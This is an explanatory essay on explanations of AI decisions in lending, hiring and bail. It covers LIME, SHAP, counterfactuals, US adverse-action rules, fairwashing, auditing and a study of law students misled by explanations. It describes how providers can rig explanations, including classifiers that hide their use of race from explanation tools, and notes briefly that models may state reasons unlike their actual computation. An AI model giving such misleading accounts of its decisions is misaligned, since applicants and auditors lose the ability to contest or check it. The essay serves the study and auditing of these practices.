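# Explanations of AI decisions: manipulation, perceived fairness and responsibility

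## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and who gives it to whom

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to score, rank or sort people, then use the results to decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a benefit. An explanation of such a decision is an account of why the system produced that output for that person. A few systems are simple enough that anyone can see why by looking at the system itself. For the rest, researchers in a field now called explainable AI have built tools that generate explanations automatically. The medical program MYCIN had an explanation component in the 1970s, before the field had its current name, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*.

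In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) defines explaining something as communicating information that lets some audience reach a justified understanding of it. The understanding has to be justified because people can feel that they understand something and be wrong. What counts as understanding also depends on the audience, in particular on what people want to do with the information and how much of it they can follow. For example, a diagnosis that helps an engineer repair a scoring model may be useless to an applicant who was refused.

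People who attach explanation tools to high-stakes decisions hope that someone will be able to check the output. In a medical example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts flu, and the tool lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then judge whether that is a sensible basis. People who use these tools also hope to make responsibility traceable, so that a person harmed by a decision can see its grounds and ask a human being to answer for them. Martens and colleagues, however, warn of an "illusion of accountability" in which the true grounds escape scrutiny.

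### The four parties

Suppose a software company (the developer) builds a credit-scoring model, a bank (the deployer) buys it, a loan officer (the human decision-maker) looks at the score and signs the decision, and an applicant (the decision subject) receives it. One organisation can fill several roles, since a large bank may build its own model, and some decisions have no human decision-maker. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) describes a similar grouping of developers, users, deployers and affected parties, and notes that it fits the definitions in the European Union's AI Act.

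Developers want to find faults in a model, and they can inspect and change it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. An explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic, a fault that accuracy figures would not have exposed. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports interviews with organisations that used explanation tools, where the main readers of explanations were engineers and data scientists, well ahead of end users and the people affected.

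The deployer decides whether anyone outside the engineering team sees an explanation, and which one. It wants staff and customers to accept the system and regulators to be satisfied. It may also want to keep some information secret. Martens and colleagues point out that even a harmless-looking explanation, such as "if your income were higher than $3,000, you would have been approved", reveals the bank's income threshold.

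The human decision-maker has to decide in each case whether to follow the system. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes doctors and bankers in this position as knowing their field well and the technology poorly, so an explanation has to use the terms of medicine or credit and leave out the mathematics. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) stresses that doctors also want to know how accepting or rejecting a recommendation would look in a malpractice suit.

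The decision subject has the most at stake and the least access. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things an explanation could do for this person: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. Contesting a decision here means challenging it and demanding that someone review or revoke it. An explanation can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. Mansi and colleagues worry that companies have economic reasons to build explanations that decision-makers can act on, but few to do the same for decision subjects. Auditors, regulators and lawyers sometimes act for the subject, but they too depend on what the developer and deployer let them see.

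### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The example throughout is a lender with a simple scoring rule. It gives applicants 2 points for every thousand euros of yearly income and 3 points for every year in their current job, and it approves anyone who scores at least 80. An applicant who earns 30 thousand euros and has been in the job for 1 year scores 60 + 3 = 63, so the lender refuses the application.

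An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it computes its output. If a model adds up points for income and years in the job, for example, the rule itself serves as the explanation, and anyone who has it can redo the sum, notice a mistyped income, or object that years in the job should not count. A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces after the fact, without changing the model. Developers use such methods when the model combines hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow, or when its owner keeps the formula secret.

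Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should not rely on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, because such explanations cannot be completely faithful, meaning that they cannot fully match what the model computes. An explanation that did would be the model itself, and the original would be unnecessary. A post-hoc explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and a reader cannot tell where. Even an explanation that reproduces every output can misdescribe the computation. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a second model that uses race could imitate the first quite well. It would yield the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the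 first model does not use race.

Rudin argues that simple models are no less accurate than complex ones, contrary to the usual defence of complex models, when the data are organised in meaningful columns such as income, age or number of convictions. She reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use. Her argument also applies to loan and benefit decisions, which rest on the same kind of data. It applies less to images, where she grants that complex models gain a great deal and that interpretability is much harder to define.

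Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful to the model, so they aim for one that is faithful near a single case. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the person's data, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple formula, typically a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the model's outputs. This formula is the simple model *g* that minimizes *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the real model *f* near the person, π defines "near", and Ω penalizes complexity. The weights in *g* are the explanation. For the lender above, a straight-line fit to the score around the applicant would return the weights 2 and 3, because the score is already a weighted sum. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model bends sharply even close to the person, no weighted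 sum will be faithful.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the gain is the difference between the person's score and an average score. SHAP needs a baseline, the reference case with which it compares the person. LIME and SHAP are both feature attributions, explanations that give each input a share of the credit for the output.

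If the lender's average applicant earns 40 thousand and has 2 years in the job, that applicant scores 86 points. Replacing the average income with the applicant's 30 thousand lowers the score by 20, to 66, and replacing the average tenure with the applicant's 1 year lowers it by another 3, to 63. Income therefore contributes −20 and tenure −3. Lundberg and Lee show that when a score is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently, each input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average, which here gives 2 × (30 − 40) for income and 3 × (1 − 2) for tenure.

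The order of the replacements makes no difference here, but in most complex models it does. If the lender also took 10 points off anyone below the average on both inputs, the whole penalty would be assigned to whichever input was replaced last. SHAP averages over every order, which assigns 5 points of the penalty to each input and gives −25 and −8. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to divide credit that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change in the model makes that input matter more. The proof applies once there is a baseline, which is chosen by whoever runs the method.

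A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement that the system returned this score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. They prefer small changes, which describe the "closest possible world" in which the person succeeds, but they recommend offering several such explanations. The applicant, who is 17 points short, would be approved with 8.5 thousand euros more income, about 5.7 more years of tenure, or both 4 thousand euros more income and 3 more years of tenure.

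The counterfactual holds only "with everything else constant", so an applicant who follows it may still be refused. Suppose the applicant finds a new job that pays exactly 8.5 thousand more. Tenure drops to zero, the score comes to 77, and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual described the model correctly but was poor advice. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest calculating changes in income together with changes in career. Martens and colleagues say that even trained data scientists confuse two related questions, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". All the methods described here address only the first.

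### Power and fairness

Lazar defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes "without their being able to do the same to you". The lender has this power because it can change every future applicant's prospects by raising the threshold from 80 to 90, and no applicant can do anything comparable to the lender. Software concentrates this kind of power. Lazar observes that before COMPAS, nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures and courts. Now the head of one company can do so by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Lazar goes on to argue that the powerful have a duty to explain, which they owe to the public at large. Whoever writes the explanation also has some of this power, since the explanation shapes what the decision subject believes and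 which remedies seem worth trying.

"Fair" can mean at least three things in this setting. Fairness of outcome concerns who ends up with what. A model is unfair in this sense if, for instance, it wrongly rejects members of one group more often than others without justification. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is reached. Lazar's requirements for it include clear rules that people can know in advance, the same treatment for like cases, and a chance to see the evidence and reasons behind an adverse decision and mount a defence. Fairness of information concerns whether the decision subject receives an account of the decision that is true, sufficient and intelligible to them.

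A decision can easily be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another. The lender applies the same rule to everyone, which counts in favour of its procedure. But its tenure points count against people who recently returned to work after years of caring for a child, and someone may reasonably call that outcome unfair. If the refusal letter mentions only income, it is true but leaves out the part of the decision most open to objection. A better letter would give the applicant better information, and perhaps a better chance to contest the refusal, without changing any scores.

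### Blame, accountability, liability and the responsibility gap

Blame, accountability and liability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Blame is a moral judgment that someone was at fault, the sort that makes resentment fitting. Accountability is a duty to answer to someone who can impose consequences. Writers on governance commonly use Bovens's definition, whose parts *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) lists as an actor, a forum, the actor's obligation to explain and justify, the forum's right to question and judge, and consequences. If the forum or the consequences are missing, giving an explanation does not make the actor accountable. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be penalised, and it can exist without fault, as when the law makes the registered keeper of a car pay for damage regardless of who was careless. A loan officer who trusted a faulty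 score in good faith might deserve no blame but still have to answer to a supervisor, while the bank, not the officer, has to pay compensation.

Learning systems make blame in particular harder to assign. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the common view that a person is responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. Under an ordinary machine's manual, the operator is responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. But a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower might one day strand an executive for half an hour, causing a meeting to fail and money to be lost. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, a situation in which a system causes harm and no person had enough control or knowledge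 to be held responsible.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts them into fatalists, who think nobody can close the gap, deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle the uncertainty, and a middle group, who propose various repairs. The lender's fixed formula creates no gap, because somebody chose the 2, the 3 and the 80 and could have foreseen every refusal they produce.

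### The case for giving reasons to a human in the loop

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) makes the most developed argument that explanations can help close the responsibility gap. Its example is a hiring system that ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. If the system is fully automatic, no person excluded her. Baum and colleagues object that nobody then has an incentive to be careful, and that April, though wronged by a human institution, has no one to be justly angry at, like the victim of a natural disaster.

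Baum and colleagues doubt that blaming the developers or the managers who bought the system will often work, because many people contributed to the system, perhaps none could have foreseen this particular output, and it may have been the least biased system anyone could build. So they propose a human in the loop, a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the decision. In the example, this is Herbert, a human resources manager.

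Herbert's presence is not enough to make him responsible, because a person is responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the morally relevant description. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault in the wiring, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. If Herbert follows the recommendation of an accredited system without seeing its grounds, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination. An explanation changes what he is in a position to know, because even if the system used her college, hobbies and postcode as stand-ins for race, a list of those factors should make an alert manager suspicious.

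The argument is strongest where Herbert and the system disagree. Say he puts April in his top three, for good but inconclusive reasons, and the system does not. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her profile soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he cannot tell, and whichever way he decides is arbitrary. If human and system agree, on the other hand, the recommendation added nothing. A recommendation without reasons is therefore either idle or damaging to the responsibility that Herbert was there to bear. ("Idle" seems too strong, since agreement can reasonably raise his confidence. The half about disagreement survives the correction.)

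Baum and colleagues want the explanation to give reasons, showing which pieces of information counted for or against April, how strongly, and which cancelled others. They find counterfactuals less helpful. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert reads that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still cannot tell whether the bribe counted against her character or only cancelled the value of her degree, and he might accept one reason and reject the other.

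Matthias had already considered human checking and called it the trivial solution. His example was a cancer-detection program for places without a pathologist, which would be pointless if a pathologist had to confirm each result. Baum and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, exempting some cases of extreme time pressure or very low stakes and leaving legal accountability aside. Their proposal is also harder to apply to AI agents that take dozens of small actions an hour. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that approving each action would defeat the point of using an agent, and they assign responsibility to the person who sets the agent's rules beforehand and inspects the results.

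A harder problem, even for one-off decisions such as hiring and lending, is that an explanation may not be faithful to the model. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a complex model may contain nothing that resembles a reason, and suggests approximating such a model with a simpler one, much as LIME does. But Rudin's objection applies here too. If the approximation leaves out the factor that led to April's rejection, Herbert is as ignorant as before and, by the argument's own standard, no more to blame. He now has a plausible list of reasons on file, though, so anyone who reviews the decision will think he understood it. Whether he meets the knowledge condition depends on the quality of an explanation that the developer and deployer chose and that he probably cannot test.

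To be responsible for a decision, Herbert needs the ability to decide otherwise as well as knowledge. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with one, two, four or all six actions available. The last emergency always ended in a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. These feelings in a simulation don't settle who deserves blame, but they suggest that a deployer could easily produce a sense of responsibility, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. A loan officer with an override button, a target of forty files a day and a manager who queries every override has something close to a pseudo-choice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare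 Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", meaning the nearest human operator, who absorbs the responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent.

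## A lender that can choose among several correct explanations

Herbert, the manager in the hiring example, depended on reasons that somebody else had drawn up, but he and the developer both wanted good hires. A refused borrower gets the reasons from the company they may want to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues from this conflict of interest. It calls a setting cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing from an explanation, as when engineers debug a model or a company develops a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. A loan refusal is adversarial. If the applicant might use the explanation to show discrimination, the bank gains little from giving real insight into its model and a good deal from an account that nobody can contest.

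People who explain themselves to each other face the same temptation, but those who expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to be honest, because they will be trusted less once a false account comes out. Bordt and colleagues point out that this no longer keeps people honest when the exchange happens only once, or when the recipient cannot test the explanation. Most people who receive a refusal letter have only one such exchange with the lender and cannot test its explanation.

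An explanation can help an applicant contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. An explanation method can measure how steeply the score changes when the applicant's details change slightly, how far the applicant is from the boundary between approval and refusal, or how the applicant compares with other people. Each is a reasonable way to identify "the reason", but they often point to different inputs. The bank chooses the method, its settings and the comparison data. It also trains the model, which influences the exact shape of the boundary. A bank that wants an explanation nobody can contest can therefore usually find one without lying.

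### One refusal, two main reasons

When the applicant who earns 30 thousand euros and has 1 year in the job is compared with the average applicant, the lender's scoring rule gives −20 for income and −3 for tenure, so income is clearly the main reason for the low score.

Now the lender changes the baseline to the average *approved* applicant, who earns 42 thousand and has 10 years in the job. That person scores 114. Income contributes 2 × (30 − 42) = −24 and tenure 3 × (1 − 10) = −27, so tenure is now the main reason. The rule, the applicant and the decision have not changed.

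Both calculations are right. One explains why the applicant scored lower than a typical applicant, and the other explains why the applicant scored lower than a typical successful one. Someone who reads only "main reason: income" cannot tell which comparison the lender used. A lender that expects people returning from childcare to object to the tenure points will prefer the baseline under which tenure explains little of the gap. Bordt and colleagues produced the same effect in a toy dataset with two population groups. When they compared a member of one group first with that group alone and then with the whole dataset, nearly all the attribution moved from one input to the other.

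Counterfactuals give the lender just as much choice. The applicant would be approved with either 8.5 thousand euros more income or about 5.7 more years of tenure, and the lender reports the smaller change. To compare euros with years, developers usually divide each change by how much that input varies in their data. If incomes typically vary by 10 thousand euros and tenure by 2 years, the income change comes to 0.85 and the tenure change to 2.8, so the lender reports the income change. In data on older, more settled customers, whose tenure varies by 8 years, the tenure change comes to 0.7, so the lender reports that instead. Wachter and colleagues already accepted that the right measure of distance depends on the case.

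The lender has only a handful of options when the model uses two inputs. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data, a standard test set that describes borrowers by 20 features. They also applied four attribution methods to one person's result from a model that predicts from twelve census items whether someone earns over $50,000. SHAP attributed a large share of the result to age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed most of it to capital gains.

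A lender can also change the explanations by choosing a different model. On the German data, Bordt and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree, which combines many small decision trees, and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Their accuracy was similar, at 76% and 74%, but for a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the tree model also worked for the regression. On breast-cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations of the same prediction for each model. Any bank tries out several models before it deploys one, so it could let the explanations influence its choice, and an outsider would struggle to prove that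 it had.

These datasets are small and tidy, and the comparisons of attribution methods are charts for individual people. They show that the main reason can change, but not how often it would change for a real lender's customers. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that the methods measure different things and so shouldn't be expected to agree, and they reply that this is their point. The reply seems right for the refusal letter, where the lender knows which question it has answered and the applicant does not. It is less convincing as support for the claim that no true reason exists, because the lender's rule has one correct description (2, 3 and 80), and the ambiguity arises when the lender has to shorten it to a main reason.

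### "Principal reasons" in American credit law

American law has long required lenders to shorten their explanations in this way. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

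For credit-scoring systems the commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of applicants who only just passed. Any other method with substantially similar results is acceptable too. So the rule itself offers a choice of baselines. Suppose that the lender's borderline approvals average 32 thousand euros and 6 years in the job:

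| Baseline | Income | Tenure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (40 thousand, 2 years) | −20 | −3 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed (32 thousand, 6 years) | −4 | −15 | Tenure |
| All approved applicants (42 thousand, 10 years) | −24 | −27 | Tenure |

A lender that uses two hundred inputs has room to list only about four, so the choice of baseline affects which ones the applicant learns about. If the lender used only two inputs, it would probably list both, and the baseline would affect only their order.

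Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this discretion gives lenders a new kind of power that lawmakers did not intend when they required explanations. They note that it isn't clear whether firms use the two methods in the commentary. They also observe that principal reasons tell applicants what weighed most heavily against them, which matters to someone who wants to know whether they were treated justly, while counterfactuals point to what would be easiest to change. A counterfactual may therefore omit a trait such as race that decided the case and that nobody can change, and the applicant could come away believing that the outcome had been within their control.

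Their strongest example concerns interest rates. A lender usually sets an interest rate as well as deciding whether to approve a loan. A counterfactual such as "with this income you would have got the loan" therefore assumes a particular rate, and the lender can choose the one that earns it the most. An applicant who would accept only a cheap loan doesn't learn how to get one, and may not realise that a cheaper loan was possible.

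Barocas and colleagues think that legally requiring lenders to give each applicant the most useful explanation would make matters worse in another way. To know whether someone can more easily change jobs or wait for a raise, the lender would have to know about their health, family and plans. People give that sort of information to lawyers, who have a duty to act in their clients' interest, but lenders have no such duty to applicants.

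The CFPB issued two circulars that pushed lenders to give more precise reasons. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) reminded lenders that use complex algorithms that it is not enough to tell applicants they missed the qualifying score. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) said that in many circumstances lenders that use AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons on the official sample forms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars only interpreted the law, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. But they no longer have the regulator's guidance on what that means for complex models,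 and they can still choose between baselines.

### Fairwashing

A lender that picks a convenient baseline still tells applicants something true about its model. Fairwashing, or using explanations to make an unfair model look fair, can be much more deceptive. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They built a classifier that used only race, labelling every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. They then disguised it and examined the explanations for the 10% of defendants whose records they had set aside for testing.

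The disguise is possible because LIME and SHAP test a model on altered records, many of which resemble no real person. A model can in principle treat these records one way and real people another. The explanation then reflects how the model treats the artificial records, while the model still sorts real defendants by race.

LIME failed completely when the disguise used one irrelevant decoy feature, ranking the decoy first for every test defendant. In one example, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero, and the decoy received a weight of 0.42. SHAP did somewhat better. Race lost first place for 84% of defendants with one decoy and 67% with two. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP's contributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average, which tends to spread the credit over several inputs. The disguise against SHAP also copied the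 race-only classifier less accurately, agreeing with it on 91% of test defendants, compared with 100% for the disguise against LIME. An auditor who read fifty SHAP explanations would find race at the top of quite a few, but a defendant who read only one probably would not see it there.

That deception needs a developer willing to rig the model. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) show that a developer can instead leave an unfair model unchanged and choose an explanation that makes it look fairer. The explanations they study are simple models that imitate the complex one across all cases, and they measure faithfulness as the share of decisions on which the two agree. Suppose a bank's model approves 250 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of ten percentage points. A simple model that copies every decision except that it approves 25 more women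 has a gap of only five points but still agrees with the bank's model on 97.5% of decisions. Rudin warned that readers cannot tell where an explanation departs from the model, and in this case the developer chooses where it does.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on four datasets, covering income, bank marketing, re-offending and credit-card default, with four types of complex model. They could always find explanations that at least halved the apparent unfairness while agreeing with the model on more than 92% of decisions in the income data, 96% in marketing, 90% in default and 81% in re-offending. Explanations tailored to one set of complainants fitted new people about as well, and many carried over to other models. On the income data, one explanation that agreed with a neural network on 95% of decisions agreed with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. The researchers had suspected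 that the explanations would fit badly in both cases, which would have helped auditors detect them. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is honest.

### What an auditor can conclude

If an auditor can submit any application to the lender's model and see the decision and the explanation, Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the explanation. The auditor can instead assemble a set of applicants, run them through the model and count who gets refused. This would work much better on Slack and colleagues' race-only classifier, for example, whose LIME explanations look harmless for every defendant. A table of its decisions by race would show 100% high-risk in one group and 0% in the other.

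*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) reports a similar view in recent work on auditing, that meaningful oversight requires at least the ability to query a model and that full access to its internals is often unrealistic. It also describes how a company that supplies the test data can select a sample that looks fair and still closely resembles its real customers. The auditor therefore needs independent data as well as access.

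Comparing outcomes can miss an unfair procedure, though. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two applicants who differ only in their group and who both get the loan, although the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. They conclude that post-hoc explanation methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a procedure is fair, because this requires causal assumptions that the data cannot supply. They only sketch a proof, and their conclusion concerns certification, so an auditor could still use an explanation as a lead and then test the model directly.

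In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) examine how well an auditor could detect a lender that selects its counterfactuals. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it is not the best one by the provider's own standard. In their example, Bob says he prefers explanations with the fewest changes. He tells Alice that she would have got her loan with up to 10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would have got it with a single change, if she were a man.

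An auditor who can rerun all of Bob's code has a fair chance of catching him if his stated standard separates good explanations from bad ones. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the nearest counterfactual, the auditor could see that nearer ones existed. When he claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, so many candidates tied that the auditor found no sign of manipulation in the first ten people's cases and found it in only eight of the first hundred.

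Bob can also choose his standard for selecting an explanation after he has seen the candidates. Hinns and colleagues list five counterfactuals for a woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. The one with the fewest changes raises her income by 3,000 euros and changes her gender to male. If Bob instead selects the one with the smallest distance on rescaled inputs, he gets a counterfactual that raises her income by 1,000 euros, makes her job permanent and adds one year to her age, but keeps her gender the same. Either standard would look reasonable in an audit report.

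Less access makes detection much harder. Many counterfactual methods search at random, so an auditor who lacks the exact starting numbers gets different results on every run. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted runs needed fewer changes on average, so the manipulated explanations scored better on a common measure of quality. Applicants who have only their letters are worst placed. In principle, they could prove cherry-picking with a single counterfactual that the lender should have preferred, but to clear the lender they would have to rule out every alternative. Hinns and colleagues show that this is impossible unless something limits the models and methods the lender could have used.

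They therefore trust rules that bind the provider beforehand more than detection afterwards. For credit notices, the CFPB could simply keep one of the two baselines in its commentary and delete the other, along with the clause that allows similar methods. The remaining baseline might not be the most helpful one for every applicant, but lenders could no longer choose a baseline with a particular complaint in mind.

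### Sturdier methods and cryptographic proofs

The attack on LIME and SHAP works only while the model can distinguish artificial records from real ones. When Slack and colleagues weakened that ability, race reappeared in both methods' explanations. A method that probes the model with realistic records should therefore be harder to fool. But those records have to be based on a reference dataset, and Bordt and colleagues warn that whoever composes the dataset can steer the explanation, as the lender did with its baseline. Auditors can also use a method the developer did not expect. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

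Another approach is to grade explanations after the fact. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues and compares the grades that correct and manipulated explanations received. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) A metric called AXE always graded the correct explanation higher, but an older metric, PGI, did not always do so. This is encouraging, but the test used a known attack, and a developer who expected AXE might design a different one. A grade for correctness also cannot settle whether income or tenure was the lender's main reason, because both calculations are correct.

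*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses a cruder trick, in which a company uses one model to make decisions and another to explain them. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which hides the model's weights but prevents the bank from changing them later. Each applicant then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant verify that the bank computed the explanation from the committed model by the stated procedure, without learning anything more about the weights. Bank and applicant both contribute to the random number that determines LIME's altered copies, so the bank cannot keep drawing new copies until it likes the result.

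The scheme is fast enough to use, at least on small models. The bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for standard LIME, and the applicant needed about a tenth of a second to check it. A variant that explains the model's behaviour at the nearest point where the decision flips took nearly five minutes per proof. The networks had two layers of 16 units each and the forests had five or six trees, so both were far smaller than many models in commercial use.

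Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme cannot stop a developer who trains the model itself to yield innocent-looking explanations. A bank could commit to a disguised race-only classifier, and applicants would receive valid proofs of misleading explanations. A commitment would do more against the milder abuse in the lender example. If the lender had to commit to its baseline along with its rule, it could still choose a convenient baseline at the start, but it could not compare one applicant with the average of all applicants and the next with the average of approved ones. The baseline would become a policy applied to everyone, which critics could challenge as a policy.

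### Interpretable models

Rudin's answer to these problems would be an interpretable model. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested interpretable models against an adversary. Hinns and colleagues have since offered a partial answer, which is that a simple model limits what its owner can hide. Suppose refused applicants know that their lender uses a weighted sum of income and tenure, and they pool their letters. If the letters imply a pattern of approvals and refusals that no such sum could produce, the lender must be using something it has not disclosed. Hinns and colleagues add that retail banks have long used such simple scorecards, but mostly by custom, so applicants cannot count on a lender using one.

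The lender in the example already has an interpretable model, though, and could still switch the main reason from income to tenure. A simple model protects the applicant only if the applicant, or someone acting for them, can see the rule. An applicant who knows the rule's numbers (2, 3 and 80) can work out the contributions against any baseline and doesn't need the lender to pick a main reason.

Wachter and colleagues recommend offering applicants several counterfactuals, but lenders have commercial reasons to refuse. Barocas and colleagues point out that partial explanations appeal to firms because they keep the model secret and make it harder for applicants to game. Suppose an applicant learns that 38.5 thousand euros with 1 year in the job would have been enough, and so would 30 thousand with 6 years and 8 months. Anyone who knows that the rule is a weighted sum can draw a straight line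 through those two points and predict every decision the lender will make. A lender that wants to keep its formula secret will therefore give each applicant only one counterfactual, and it will choose which one.

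## Experiments in which convincing explanations support wrong answers

A lender that gives applicants only the explanation it prefers gains little if they realize it chose the explanation to suit itself. Researchers have tested whether people do realize this. The first tests used law students and a model for bail decisions, and more recent ones used language models, which can write reasons for almost any answer.

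Explanations can mislead people in different ways. The provider may intend to deceive. A model may state reasons that do not match how it computed its answer, even though no one planned this. A reader may also take fluent, orderly prose as a sign that the answer is right. The experiments often mix these causes, even though the causes call for different remedies. Punishing deceptive providers, for example, would not help when an honest provider's model states the wrong reasons.

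### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, ran the first systematic test. They recruited 47 law students who all knew something about how American judges decide on bail. The students marked which of 37 items in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants a model should use to predict whether someone would flee or commit another crime, and which it should ignore. They most often chose race and gender as items to ignore, and earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court as items to use.

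Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two favoured features. It consisted of if-then rules, so they could also show it to people directly and test whether anyone who understood it would accept it. They generated three explanations, each a separate set of rules that agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of defendants. One used race, gender and both favoured features, another used none of the four, and the third left out race and gender but included the favoured features, which played no part in the model.

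In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one explanation of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% said yes, as did 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender. The share was 70% among those whose explanation used none of the four items, and 88% among those whose explanation left out race and gender but included the favourites.

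The bail model is Rudin's re-arrest example in reverse. Rules that leave out race can imitate a model that uses race, because other items carry much of the same information. If one of those items matched race exactly, the imitation would be perfect.

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a rise from one in ten to more than two in three is hard to attribute to chance. The students wrongly assumed that a factor missing from the explanation was also missing from the model, and they had no way to check. They weren't careless, since Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, and nearly all the students who saw race and gender in an explanation rejected the model.

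### What a false reason adds to a false label

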